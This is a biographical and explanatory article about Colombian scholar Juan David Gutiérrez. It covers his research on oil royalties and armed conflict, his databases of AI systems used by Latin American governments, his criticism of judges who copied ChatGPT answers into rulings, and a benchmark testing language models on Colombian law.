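# Juan David Gutiérrez: career and work on AI in government and the courts

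## Who is Juan David Gutiérrez, and how did he come to study AI?

Juan David Gutiérrez is a Colombian lawyer and public policy scholar who studies how Latin American governments and courts use artificial intelligence. He is an associate professor at the School of Government of the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. He also directs the university's master's programme in law, technology and digital society, and leads Systems of Public Algorithms, a project that records the AI systems governments use and the rules for them. He drew attention outside Colombia in early 2023, when he publicly criticised a judge in Cartagena for copying answers from ChatGPT into a ruling on a child's health care. Since then he has trained judges for UNESCO and written for it on how legislatures regulate AI.

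Gutiérrez began studying AI fairly late, after years of consulting, a period in competition law, and a doctorate on oil money and armed groups.

### Law, economics and Oxford

Gutiérrez earned a law degree from the Pontificia Universidad Javeriana in Bogotá and then a joint LLM in law and economics from the University of Bologna and Erasmus University Rotterdam. He has also been a consultant on law and public policy, with clients including governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, multilateral organisations, civil society groups, trade associations and companies. A Universidad de los Andes biography, written for an event held in 2023 or later, gives no dates for his degrees but says he had almost 20 years of consulting experience. If that is right, he was already advising clients in the mid-2000s, before he went to Oxford.

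He matriculated there in 2010 to study public policy in Latin America, according to St Antony's College in *Juan David Gutierréz*. He holds a master's degree and a doctorate from Oxford. He did the doctorate at the Blavatnik School of Government as a member of another college, St Catherine's. The economists Diego Sánchez-Ancochea and Paul Collier supervised his doctorate, and the Newton-Caldas Fund and Colfuturo funded it.

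### The thesis: oil royalties as a prize

A series of econometric studies had found that Colombian municipalities with large oil and mining revenues performed worse than those without them. Gutiérrez, who signed his Oxford work with both surnames, set out to explain why in his thesis, *Oil and State Capture* (Gutiérrez Rodríguez, 2018). He planned to measure factors such as the size of the local bureaucracy and how far public projects overran. The thesis turned to the war after armed groups kept coming up in his interviews with officials, watchdog agencies, companies and journalists. One former official had been in charge of suspending royalty payments when a project showed gross irregularities. A mayor once came to ask this official for the money back, saying that it was better to be prosecuted than killed by the paramilitaries who were waiting for the project.

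So Gutiérrez's question became how oil revenues affect the outbreak, duration and intensity of local armed conflict. Most statistical studies across countries had found some link between oil and civil war, but researchers had proposed so many explanations that nobody could say which ones applied. Work on Colombia had mostly described guerrillas and paramilitaries looting and extorting the oil industry, while Gutiérrez studied municipal governments.

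His argument depends on how Colombia shares out royalties, which companies pay for the right to extract oil. Until 1973 a producing municipality received 5% of them. From 1974 it received 12.5%, on a royalty set at 20% of the oil's gross value, so its share of that value rose from well under 1% to 2.5%. The decentralisation reforms of the late 1980s and early 1990s then let mayors choose the investment projects and the contractors, which made municipalities worth capturing. An armed group would ally itself with local politicians and interfere in the election, through violence and other means. Once its ally had won, the group received public money. Gutiérrez named this the "subnational-government-as-target" mechanism. In the abstract of a 2018 talk at the University of Oxford, *Oil Wealth and Armed Conflict in Colombia*, he presented it as a local variant of "state-as-target", a mechanism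 already in the literature.

He tested the idea on two cases, covering the early 1960s to 2017. Arauca, in the north-east, produces oil. Tolú and Coveñas, on the coast, do not, but they received royalties because oil is exported through a port there. Including them helps separate the effect of royalties from the effect of local oil production. He spent five months on fieldwork in municipalities rich in royalties and used process tracing, reconstructing the chain of events in a case to see whether each step of a proposed explanation took place. He also had to redefine when a conflict begins, because the usual thresholds (25 or 1,000 battle deaths in a year) were designed for countries. For municipalities, he distinguished an armed group's arrival from its first act of violence.

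He found that armed groups' pursuit of oil royalties was associated with their first use of violence against the population, though oil was not the main reason they came to these places. The early targets included people who managed or monitored the money. The evidence on duration was mixed. Royalties kept armed groups running and seemed to encourage splinter groups around peace processes, but oil wealth also paid for a stronger army, which concentrated on oil areas. The link with intensity was weaker still. The pursuit of royalties widened the range of people the groups attacked, but other factors better explained how many civilians they harmed.

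Both cases are places with abundant royalties, so they can show how capture worked there better than how common it was. In a journal article he wrote as a doctoral student, *The connection between oil wealth and internal armed conflicts* (Gutiérrez Rodríguez, 2019), Gutiérrez studied a third municipality, oil-producing San Vicente de Chucurí, over the same decades and with the same method. He argued that its own oil, together with spillovers from neighbouring oil regions, helps to explain both the onset and the intensity of the conflict. His conclusion about intensity is firmer there than in the thesis.

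### Competition law

Besides oil, Gutiérrez worked on competition law, which covers cartels, mergers and the abuse of market power and suits someone trained in both law and economics. A University of Haifa biography describes him as teaching competition law at the Javeriana and public policy at the Andes, and as director of the Latin American chapter of ASCOLA, an international association of competition law scholars. Since 2018 he has served as a non-governmental adviser to the International Competition Network, where national competition authorities compare practices and agree on recommendations.

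The biography, which an academic host abroad used to introduce him, has no date. It includes his doctorate, and his thesis is dated 25 December 2018, so the biography is from 2019 at the earliest. It doesn't mention AI. It also shows that he had taught at the Universidad de los Andes before he took up his present post there.

### The turn to AI

Why he changed subject is unclear. His biographies from universities and other institutions list his posts and degrees without giving a reason, and he gives none in his first articles on AI. The dates do narrow down when the change happened.

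His article on San Vicente de Chucurí came out in April 2019. By the time of the Cartagena ruling, at the end of January 2023, he was a professor at the Universidad del Rosario, another Bogotá university. The news agency AFP already called him an expert in the regulation and governance of AI in a report that Courthouse News ran as *Colombian judge uses ChatGPT in ruling*. Gutiérrez's *Sistemas automatizados de toma de decisiones en el sector público colombiano* (2023), a set of slides on automated systems in the Colombian state, cites an online observatory of AI projects run by the Inter-American Development Bank and UNESCO. The reference list gives the date of consultation as 27 December 2022, a month before the ruling. This is only one bibliography entry, but it and AFP's description suggest that the ChatGPT affair made Gutiérrez visible on a subject he was already working on.

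On 23 February 2023, Gutiérrez published a long critique of the Cartagena ruling and a second Colombian case. His article *Judges and Magistrates in Peru and Mexico Have ChatGPT Fever*, published on 19 April, covered the same practice in two more countries. Its byline described him as an associate professor at the Rosario who researched and taught public policy and AI. The slides, posted online in August, have an Andes email address, so he seems to have changed universities between April and August 2023. By then he had a database of 113 systems in 51 Colombian public bodies.

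Gutiérrez's new subject has more in common with his doctoral work than it might seem. He had begun his doctorate by asking how local governments manage public money, and in his thesis he listed opacity, along with scale and source, among the features that made oil revenue special. In the slides, he wrote of government algorithms that "opacity is the rule". In both cases he was asking what officials do with a resource that outsiders cannot easily inspect, though he doesn't give this as a motive in either work.

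### The terms he works with

Four terms recur in his work on AI. The slides define the first two.

An **automated decision system** is software that helps officials make a decision or makes it for them. Gutiérrez uses the legal scholar Rashida Richardson's longer definition, which covers any use of computation that aids or replaces government decisions affecting people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. The software doesn't have to use AI, so a fixed formula that ranks applicants for a benefit would count.

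**Algorithmic transparency** means that the public can access key information about an algorithm and an explanation of how, when and why an organisation uses it to make decisions. Gutiérrez adds a stricter standard, "meaningful" transparency, which requires enough information to assess how well the algorithm performs. A ministry that published only a system's name and purpose would not meet this stricter standard.

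A **large language model** (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on text and writes answers to questions. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on one. In their introduction to *Inteligencia artificial*, a book they edited together, Gutiérrez and Manrique (2025) treat LLMs as the emblematic example of generative AI, which finds patterns in existing data and uses them to produce new content.

A **hallucination** is fluent but false or invented output from a language model. Gutiérrez encountered this problem while writing his February 2023 critique for Verfassungsblog, *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts*. He asked ChatGPT the Cartagena judge's questions again and asked for Constitutional Court of Colombia rulings that supported its answers. ChatGPT made up the facts and reasoning of one ruling and cited another that did not exist.

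### At the Andes

Gutiérrez became director of the master's programme after he became a professor. The university's event biography, from 2023 or later, still lists the data protection scholar Nelson Remolina as the programme's director. The 2025 book, which the university press published in October, lists Gutiérrez, so he took over sometime between the two.

Gutiérrez edited the book with Rubén Manrique, a computer engineer. Its ten chapters bring together Andes researchers from fields including history, philosophy, engineering and public health. Gutiérrez's own chapter, written with the political scientist Sarah Muñoz Cadena, is on AI in the public sector of Latin America and the Caribbean.

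Gutiérrez's teaching includes semester-long projects in which teams of students study a public problem and write a report for a real client. He describes these projects in *Aprender a pensar y escribir por uno mismo*, an essay on learning to write in the age of language models. He also co-leads a roundtable on AI regulation that the Universidad de los Andes runs with the Universidad Externado.

### Advisory roles

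Much of his influence outside the university comes from his work with international bodies. The table lists his roles in AI governance and an earlier one in competition policy.

| Body | Role or task | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Competition Network | Non-governmental adviser | Since 2018 | University of Haifa |
| Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body with expert working groups | Member of the group of experts; co-leader of its project on algorithmic transparency in the public sector | Not given | St Antony's College |
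| UNESCO | Member of its expert network on AI and the rule of law; trained judges from 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries | Training in November 2023 | UNESCO |
| UNESCO | Wrote a consultation paper on AI regulation | 2024 | Gutiérrez |
| UN Development Programme (UNDP) | Advice on AI governance | Not given | St Antony's College |
| UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) | Advice on AI governance | Not given | St Antony's College |
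| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Advice on AI governance | Not given | St Antony's College |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Advice on AI governance | Not given | St Antony's College |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation | Advice on AI governance | Not given | St Antony's College |

UNESCO's training for judges took place at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in Costa Rica. According to UNESCO's *AI in the Courtroom* (2024), Colombia's Constitutional Court later invited testimony from Gutiérrez when it reviewed the Cartagena case. In *Consultation Paper on AI Regulation* (2024), Gutiérrez sorted the world's AI laws and bills into nine approaches for legislators. UNESCO took public comments on the draft until 19 September and planned to present a revised version that October in Geneva, at the assembly of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments.

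The last five rows are harder to assess because the St Antony's College profile does not describe what he did for any of them. Each could refer to a signed report or a single afternoon's consultation.

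## What has he found about the AI systems that Latin American governments use?

By early 2026, Gutiérrez and his team had recorded more than 1,000 AI systems in the region's public sector. Of those in operation, the largest groups serve public security and the courts. In the team's 2025 counts, more than half used personal data. The team has learned much less about what the systems cost or how well they work, because governments rarely publish that information.

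Gutiérrez started from the lack of public information about these systems. In an official questionnaire for 2021, 233 of 2,939 Colombian public bodies (8%) reported using AI or robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed clerical steps. It was much harder to find out which systems they used and for what. Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez (2023) pointed out in *Transparencia algorítmica y Estado Abierto en Colombia* that most ethical frameworks for AI list transparency among their main values, yet few state bodies report systematically on their systems.

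Sometimes the law requires secrecy. In his 2023 slides, Gutiérrez cited Colombia's Law 2294 of 2023, under which the algorithm that estimates people's incomes is confidential. The same article of the law requires the government to set a date from which the income register will be the only tool for targeting subsidies and social programmes. Someone who lost a subsidy would then be unable to check the decision against a public formula.

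### How the team builds its databases

According to *Informe de los Repositorios 1.0* (Gutiérrez, Muñoz-Cadena and colleagues, 2025), Gutiérrez began preparing the project in 2022 with two young researchers, Sarah Muñoz Cadena and Michelle Castellanos-Sánchez. Their first database, which covered the 113 Colombian systems, came out in 2023. David Stiven Peralta and Sebastián Hurtado joined a year later, and the School of Government, which funds the work, launched it as Systems of Public Algorithms on 18 March 2025. The team writes that the project would probably not exist without the help of María Paz Hermosilla, who directs GobLab at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile and had already built a repository (a public online directory) of Chilean government algorithms.

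Of the two databases that record systems, the Colombian one covers automated decision systems, which include robotic process automation as well as AI, while the regional one covers only AI. Both include pilots and suspended or abandoned systems. They cover national and local public bodies, including state companies and higher education institutions.

The researchers work mostly from published material: official websites, other repositories, company and press reports, academic articles, and studies by civil society groups and multilateral organisations. In Colombia they also file formal information requests, observe systems directly and use answers that the National Planning Department obtained from public bodies. They fill in up to 25 fields for each regional system and up to 59 for each Colombian one. *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez et al., 2025) states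 that 38% of the regional systems had not appeared in any other repository. This suggests that the other repositories have substantial gaps, which the project helps to fill.

### The latest counts

The regional database held 735 systems in March 2025 and 772 in May. By February 2026, it held 929 systems whose status the team knew, according to *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados* (Gutiérrez, 2026). Of these, 721 were in operation, 79 were in pilots, and 53 were pilots that had not been scaled up. Public bodies had suspended another 26 and discontinued 50. In a notice marking its first anniversary in March 2026, the project, called Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos in Spanish, reported more than 1,000 systems in 27 countries. This total is compatible with the 929, which excludes systems of unknown status.

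The last detailed count for Colombia, from May 2025, lists 400 automated decision systems, of which 306 were in operation and 49 were being piloted. Of those 355 active systems, 225 used AI and the rest used robotic process automation. The anniversary notice says only that the total had passed 400.

The growth in the regional count is not a reliable measure of how fast governments are adopting AI. Between March and May 2025, for example, the number of systems recorded for Peru rose from 26 to 39 because two Peruvian colleagues supplied leads. Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that a low count for a country may reflect how little its government publishes, and they note that the countries with the most recorded systems also have their own repositories. The team's location probably also contributes to Colombia's first place, since the team has sources there that it lacks elsewhere.

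A country may also have many AI systems because its agencies coordinate poorly. Argentina's national government has one chatbot, Tina, which handles more than 446 procedures for 55 agencies, while Colombia's national public bodies have 24 separate chatbots.

The breakdown by sector has a similar bias. Of the 721 systems in operation in February 2026, 163 served public security and 131 served justice, together about 41%. Only five served defence, and the team attributes such low numbers to legal secrecy. Gutiérrez concluded in 2023 that the Colombian records were missing police and security tools, so the count for public security, the largest category, may also be too low.

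### The chapter with Muñoz Cadena

Gutiérrez and Muñoz Cadena analysed the 735-system version in their chapter of the book that Gutiérrez and Manrique edited. The sample covers systems that public bodies had piloted or put into use over roughly the past decade.

| How the authors sorted the systems | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Country or territory | Colombia 254, Brazil 112, Mexico 103, Chile 69, Argentina 46, Uruguay 36, Peru 26, Ecuador 19, Panama 12, Costa Rica 8, Dominican Republic 7, El Salvador 6, Paraguay 5, Puerto Rico 5, Belize 4, Honduras 4, Guatemala 3, Jamaica 3, Bahamas 2, Guyana 2; one each in Barbados, Bolivia, Grenada, Nicaragua, Trinidad and Tobago, and Venezuela |
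| Function of the public body | General public services 228, economic affairs 193, public order and safety 127, health 66, education 56, social protection 27, environment 18, housing 10, defence 5, recreation and culture 3, supranational 2 |
| Type of tool | Chatbot 148, anomaly detection 117, facial recognition 104, prediction 92, object recognition 79, pattern recognition 64, recommendation 52, classification 44, sound recognition 18, other human-machine support 12, voicebot 5 |
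| Government process the tool could support | Law enforcement 304, public services and participation 180, policy analysis and monitoring 143, internal management 94, granting benefits 14 |

The country figures add up to 732, which is less than the total because the total also includes a few systems that international bodies run. The second row uses a United Nations classification that describes the public body rather than the tool, so a transport agency's chatbot would count under economic affairs. The last two rows show more about what the software is for, and law enforcement is well ahead in them. Only 14 systems help to grant benefits, although a mistake in one could leave someone without income.

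Gutiérrez and his co-authors found that 54% of the systems used personal data and 29% did not. They could not tell from the public record whether the remaining 17% did.

The chapter probably swaps the labels on two of its figures. It gives 547 systems for interactions between government and citizens and 253 for interactions within government, but concludes that officials are the main users. That conclusion fits only the figures in the team's mid-2025 report, which gives 540 systems within government and 256 for citizens.

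### One chatbot through the policy cycle

The authors also sorted systems by their place in the policy cycle, a textbook model of how governments deal with public problems. In the version they use, a government decides which problems deserve its attention (agenda-setting), designs a response (formulation), carries it out (implementation) and checks what it achieved (evaluation). One system can support several stages. The authors acknowledge critics' objection that the model makes policymaking look rigid and linear, but they find its simplicity useful for organising a subject that few people have studied.

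They illustrate the stages with 16 tools from eight countries. One is Chatico, a chatbot that Bogotá's city government has run since November 2021. At the agenda-setting stage, it collects residents' concerns, including through the Causas Ciudadanas programme, which lets them propose issues for the city to take up. At the formulation stage, it lets people vote on proposals. The city reported that 34% of participation in the 2022 vote on its participatory budget came through Chatico.

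Chatico also supports implementation by answering questions about city services and social programmes. During a water shortage, for example, it told residents when rationing would reach their area. It supports evaluation indirectly, by letting people follow what happens to the causes the city has selected.

Gutiérrez and Muñoz Cadena warn officials against treating what Chatico collects as the views of the whole city. They cite an estimate that about 32% of Latin Americans have no internet access, and add that outsiders could use bots to inflate demand for a service.

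Of the 225 active AI systems in the Colombian database, 99% could support policy implementation, 24% formulation, 20% agenda-setting and 15% evaluation. Because almost all of them could support implementation, the other three categories are more useful for distinguishing between them. The researchers judged what each system could contribute from its description, so these figures don't show that any policy improved.

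### What the records leave out

An entry in the database means that a public body piloted or used a system, but the available documents seldom show whether the system works or harms anyone. Among the 355 active Colombian systems, the team found public information on funding sources for 13%, on the amount invested for 28% and on procurement for 14%. It found nothing about results for almost three-quarters of the systems. Most of the available results came from the public bodies that ran the systems.

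Information is incomplete even for the 16 illustrative cases, which the authors chose partly because information was available. In three cases, they inferred the underlying technique from descriptions. They also could not confirm whether a Peruvian ministry was still a partner in AnemiaApp, which estimates haemoglobin from a photograph of the lower eyelid.

The chapter's most impressive result comes from Alice, a tool Brazil's comptroller general uses to look for irregularities in public tenders. Between 2015 and 2022, its alerts and the action that followed led officials to adjust, suspend or cancel 58 tenders and competitions worth 8.61 billion reais. But this figure comes from the Brazilian government and measures the value of the contracts, not the money saved. It also doesn't measure how many alerts were false.

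Gutiérrez and his co-authors do not assume that adopting AI brings benefits, and they cite a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that ended up discriminating against vulnerable people. They recommend that Latin American governments publish information about their systems without waiting for requests, and assess a tool's likely impact before deploying it where human rights are at stake. They also argue that software cannot make the value judgements that policy requires. They leave to future research why public bodies adopt these systems and what makes some succeed.

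### The GPAI transparency project

Gutiérrez has studied the same problem worldwide through the GPAI project on algorithmic transparency, which he leads with Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town. The project covers the instruments governments use to make their algorithms visible and how well public repositories serve potential users. GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), the first report, surveyed the instruments and mapped 80 repositories. The project's experts planned three follow-up case studies, including interviews with various stakeholders, according to the OECD's page for *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2025).

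*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) examines repositories in Chile, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Arriagada and Garrido wrote it with help from colleagues at those repositories, and both work at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, which runs the Chilean one. They were well placed to learn how the repositories operate, but the study was not an independent evaluation.

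Arriagada and Garrido also wrote a third report, which recommends ways for governments to make public algorithms more transparent. The reports are not official GPAI or OECD policy, because the member countries did not have to approve them. In its second phase, the project has moved towards practical help, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, a project page by CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports GPAI's work. The aims include writing guidance for public bodies and refining the template that the UK uses to record algorithmic tools.

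By February 2026 Gutiérrez had a database of 83 repositories around the world, 75 of them active. Their ten most common fields include a system's name, its purpose, the unit responsible for it, its data sources and whether it uses personal data. But they give little or no information about costs, procurement, audits, results and impact, where Gutiérrez said "the lights are off". The gaps he found in Colombia are evidently common elsewhere.

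### The rules public bodies set for themselves

In December 2025 Gutiérrez and Hurtado published another database, of the guidelines, internal policies and similar instruments that tell public bodies how to develop, buy and use AI. Systems of Public Algorithms (2025) reported 113 instruments from more than 30 jurisdictions, and the anniversary notice a few months later put the number above 150. The United States had the most in the December version, with 20, followed by Argentina with 16 and Australia with 13. Colombia had four. Of the 113 instruments, 66 came from the Americas, 25 from Europe, 14 from Oceania, eight from Asia and none from Africa.

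Governments adopted 19 of these instruments from 2007 to 2022 and 94 from 2023 to 2025. About 38% deal specifically with generative AI. Slightly more than half are binding, and on average each covers five of the six phases in a system's life, from design to retirement.

As with the records of systems, an entry shows that a rule exists, but not whether anyone follows it. One rule that has had a visible result is a joint directive on algorithmic transparency from Colombia's inspector general's office and ombudsman. Under it, the country's central bank, Banco de la República, now publishes a list of its own algorithmic systems, the *Inventario de transparencia algorítmica*, which it last modified on 30 March 2026.

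## What has he found about judges who use ChatGPT, and what does he advise?

Gutiérrez has documented judges in Colombia, Peru and Mexico who relied on ChatGPT without showing that they had checked its answers. About a third of the Colombian court staff he surveyed with David Stiven Peralta in 2024 used AI tools at work, mostly free ones, and they often used them to look up the law. He does not want to ban the tools, but he advises judges to learn how they work, disclose their use and check every output against a reliable source. In October 2026 he and Rubén Manrique published a test of 15 language models on Colombian law, which is the strongest support so far for that advice.

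### The Cartagena ruling

A single mother in Cartagena wanted her son's health insurer to waive the fees for his autism therapies and pay for transport. She brought a tutela, a fast court action that anyone in Colombia can use to protect a fundamental right, and won in December 2022. The insurer appealed to Judge Juan Manuel Padilla, who upheld the decision. Gutiérrez dates Padilla's ruling to 31 January 2023, but Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), in which Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case, dates it to 30 January.

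After giving his grounds, Padilla wrote that he would use AI to extend the arguments for his decision. He then copied four questions and ChatGPT's answers into the ruling. He asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from therapy fees, whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases, whether the fee is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. All four answers favoured the child. ChatGPT attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, whereas the Constitutional Court later based it on two other laws and a decree.

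Gutiérrez got slightly different answers when he repeated the questions. He also asked ChatGPT for precedents, and it invented rulings, as it could for a judge who made the same request. None of those invented rulings appeared in Padilla's judgment, which cited a Constitutional Court ruling on a very similar case.

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Gutiérrez argued that Padilla had treated the chatbot "as if it was an oracle". ChatGPT's answers filled two of the ruling's seven pages, and Gutiérrez called them "determinant" because the questions were about the core of the case. Padilla had written that he would corroborate the information, but Gutiérrez found no sign in the ruling that he had. Gutiérrez also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily.

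He made the same criticism of María Victoria Quiñones, a magistrate in the Colombian department of Magdalena. Ten days after Padilla's ruling, in an order for a hearing in the metaverse, she quoted ChatGPT's answers to questions about what an avatar is and how to verify who is behind one. Gutiérrez pointed out that these details matter because a court has to know whether the people in front of it really represent the parties.

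Padilla defended his use of ChatGPT in an AFP report carried by Courthouse News, arguing that it did the work of a secretary in "an organized, simple and structured manner" and could shorten the courts' response times. He also argued that the judge still decides. He later testified to the Constitutional Court that he had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT, and that its answers matched the court's case law. He thought the tool suited recurring cases on which the case law is settled.

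This was a reasonable defence of the result, since the lower court had already found for the child without a chatbot. It was a weaker defence of using ChatGPT to save time. Gutiérrez replied that a judge who properly checks unreliable text will spend the time the tool was supposed to save. Padilla told the court that he had stopped using ChatGPT after the criticism on social media.

Gutiérrez proposed four standards for judges, clerks and lawyers:

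- **Informed use:** the user understands the tool's limits and risks and makes sure it suits the task.
- **Transparent use:** the user discloses it in the proceedings.
- **Ethical use:** the user marks which passages the AI wrote.
- **Responsible use:** the user checks the output rigorously against reliable sources and reports having done so.

### Peru and Mexico

Two cases from March 2023 show why disclosure and understanding are separate requirements. In Peru, a judge dividing child support between two parents cited ChatGPT's help in choosing the mathematical method. He gave only a link to his conversation, which nobody else could open to see what he had asked.

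In Mexico, Reyes Rodríguez Mondragón, who presided over the country's highest electoral court, read out ChatGPT's answers from his phone during a hearing. The case was about whether "you know who" in a party's advertisements meant President López Obrador. Rodríguez was open about what he had asked the chatbot, but Gutiérrez objected that he had relied on it for a question of fact. Another member of the court, José Luis Vargas, said at the hearing that such systems still made quite a few errors.

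### What the Constitutional Court requires

The Constitutional Court ruled on the Cartagena case on 2 August 2024. Before ruling, it heard from more than twenty people and institutions, including Gutiérrez and OpenAI, and put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT.

The Constitutional Court disagreed with Gutiérrez on the main point. It held that Padilla had not violated due process, because he had made and justified his decision before he used ChatGPT. The court inferred this from the written judgment, in which the chatbot's answers come after the solution. Padilla's testimony was consistent with this, but the order of a written judgment is limited evidence of when the judge made up his mind.

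The court did agree that Padilla had fallen short on transparency and responsibility. According to a plain-language summary by the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), the council that administers Colombia's courts, copying out the questions and answers was not enough disclosure, and some of the information he included was not entirely accurate. But he protected the family's privacy by entering no personal data.

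The ruling allows judges to use AI under four main conditions. They must interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give the reasons and make the decision themselves; a decision made by an AI is invalid. They must tell the parties about the tool, explain how it works and why they needed it, and show where its output appears. They must have training, verify the information, and make sure the system was trained on recent data relevant to Colombia. They must also protect personal data. The condition about training data will be hard to meet with a commercial chatbot, because companies seldom disclose that data in detail.

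Judges may use AI for administration, for finding case law and for correcting or summarising texts under supervision, but they may not ask a general chatbot how to resolve a case. Padilla's question about whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases would probably break that rule.

These conditions resemble Gutiérrez's 2023 standards, with privacy added. The court consulted many others, so the resemblance doesn't establish that he influenced the court. The court also shared his doubt that these tools save time, warning that searching with a general tool and then verifying the results could add to a judge's workload. It encouraged the judiciary to build its own tool specialised in Colombian law, and ordered the council to issue guidelines within four months.

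The council adopted them on 16 December 2024. They tell court staff not to use the free versions of general chatbots. In 2026 the Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had filed made-up legal material generated by AI without checking it, El Cronista reported.

### Three surveys of Colombian court staff

The individual cases could not show how common the practice was, so Gutiérrez and Peralta analysed three surveys from 2024 for *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (2025). Two covered judges and staff who took a 50-hour course on AI that the Universidad de los Andes ran with the judiciary council. The council sent the third to all court personnel, and more than 8% responded.

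| Survey | Responses | Had used any AI tool for work | Had used generative AI for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the course | 1,391 | 34% | 26% |
| End of the course | 824 | 56% | 44% |
| Judiciary council, July 2024 | 3,152 | 29% | Not given |

In their longer report, *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2025), Gutiérrez and Peralta found that ChatGPT was the most popular tool, with 38% of users, followed by Copilot (20%) and Gemini (11%). Between 79% and 85% of respondents used free versions. This worried Gutiérrez and Peralta because most companies that offer free chatbots reserve the right to train future models on what users enter, which could include confidential case material.

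In the course surveys, the most common use of chatbots was searching for case law (59%), followed by legislation and definitions (about half each). An invented or outdated answer can do real damage in these tasks. At the start of the course, only 4% said they used the answers without checking or correcting them, and at the end 1% did. But these figures are self-reported, and Padilla also said he had checked the answers.

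The course had stressed the limits of chatbots, yet the share who used them to search for case law was still 59% when it ended. Gutiérrez and Peralta concluded that training alone will not ensure responsible use. They suggested combining it with measures such as blocking unsafe tools on court devices, requiring staff to anonymise documents and giving them more secure alternatives. At least three-quarters of the respondents supported mandatory rules for court personnel.

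None of the samples was random, and people who sign up for an AI course are probably keener on AI than their colleagues. The increase during the course is also uncertain because only 58% of participants answered the final survey, the researchers could not match answers from the same person, and there was no control group.

### The UNESCO survey and guidelines

Gutiérrez had already carried out a similar survey for UNESCO at the end of 2023, which received 563 responses from judges, prosecutors, lawyers and others in 96 countries. Of the respondents, 44% had used AI tools for work, but half of those users had done so only monthly or once. Some 69% saw risks in using generative AI in the justice system. Only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines on AI or provided training resources, according to the Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems*. The respondents came from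 UNESCO's network, so the figures do not represent the world's judges.

He then wrote draft guidelines of the kind most courts lacked, the *Draft UNESCO Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts* (Gutiérrez, 2024), in collaboration with Kalliopi Terzidou of the University of Luxembourg. Fortune (2024) reported that UNESCO invited comments until 5 September 2024 and expected to release the final version that November. But UNESCO was still presenting a draft at that year's Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference, according to IGF's *Guidelines for the use of AI Systems by Judiciary* (2024).

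The final version came about a year late, with a launch set for 4 December 2025. It contains 15 principles and emphasizes human oversight, ethics and auditability, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. The guidance is for both court systems and individual judges. UNESCO intends it as a reference point for national and local rules, according to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. Its effect therefore depends on how each court system uses it.

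Colombia offers the clearest sign of uptake of UNESCO's guidelines. Its judiciary council worked with UNESCO on the country's own guidelines, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*. The council adopted those a year before UNESCO released its final text, so this was cooperation on a related document, not adoption of the final text. SUFE's *UNESCO and University of Oxford launch a free global course on AI* describes a free course for judges that the two institutions built on the UNESCO guidelines.

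### How well do the models know Colombian law?

Gutiérrez based his 2023 warnings on a few conversations with one chatbot. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested them systematically. An earlier study by Manrique, Gutiérrez and Michelle Castellanos had given five models 458 questions in the style of bar exams from Bolivia, Colombia and Puerto Rico, and the best model got 79.7% right. Those questions were all multiple choice, so the results reveal little about how a model writes a legal answer.

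The new benchmark has 1,042 questions on ten areas of Colombian law: 305 multiple-choice, 682 short-answer, and 55 that describe a legal problem to analyse. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions. A legal assistant and three specialists reviewed them, dropping 42 of the 1,084 they received and editing most of the rest. The team then tested 15 models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the multiple-choice questions, with 90.5% right, and the weakest model got 57.7%. On written answers no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness. This is not the share of answers that were right. Two language models, one of them also among the 15 being tested, compared each answer with one written by an expert, and most of the score came from a measure called F1:

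F1 = 2 × matching claims ÷ (claims in the answer + claims in the expert's answer)

Suppose an answer makes six claims and the expert's makes four, and three match. F1 is then (2 × 3) ÷ (6 + 4), or 0.6. The final score is 75% F1 and 25% similarity of meaning. A model can therefore lose marks for a correct point that the expert left out, which is one reason a score of 0.451 doesn't mean "wrong more than half the time".

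The citation results are easier to interpret. On a subset of 350 questions, another automatic judge classified 5,140 references to numbered legal norms, such as articles and laws. It rated 53.2% as correct. Another 45.2% cited a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% cited a norm that did not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B.

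Every model scored well on relevance (0.73 to 0.82), which measures how directly an answer addresses the question, whether or not the answer is true. But across 11,055 written answers, the correlation between relevance and correctness was only 0.08. A model can stay on topic and still name the wrong article or judge. One of the hardest questions asked who wrote the Constitutional Court's ruling on the Padilla case (Juan Carlos Cortés González), and the models averaged 0.07 on it.

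Taking the most common answer from several models did not help either. On the multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% right, less than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option, so they often outvoted those that were right.

The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because the models had no internet access or legal sources. A few questions depended on documents that the models never received. Developers have since released stronger models. However, access to sources may not solve the problem. Manrique and colleagues cite a study of American legal research tools that retrieved sources and still answered wrongly 17% to 33% of the time.

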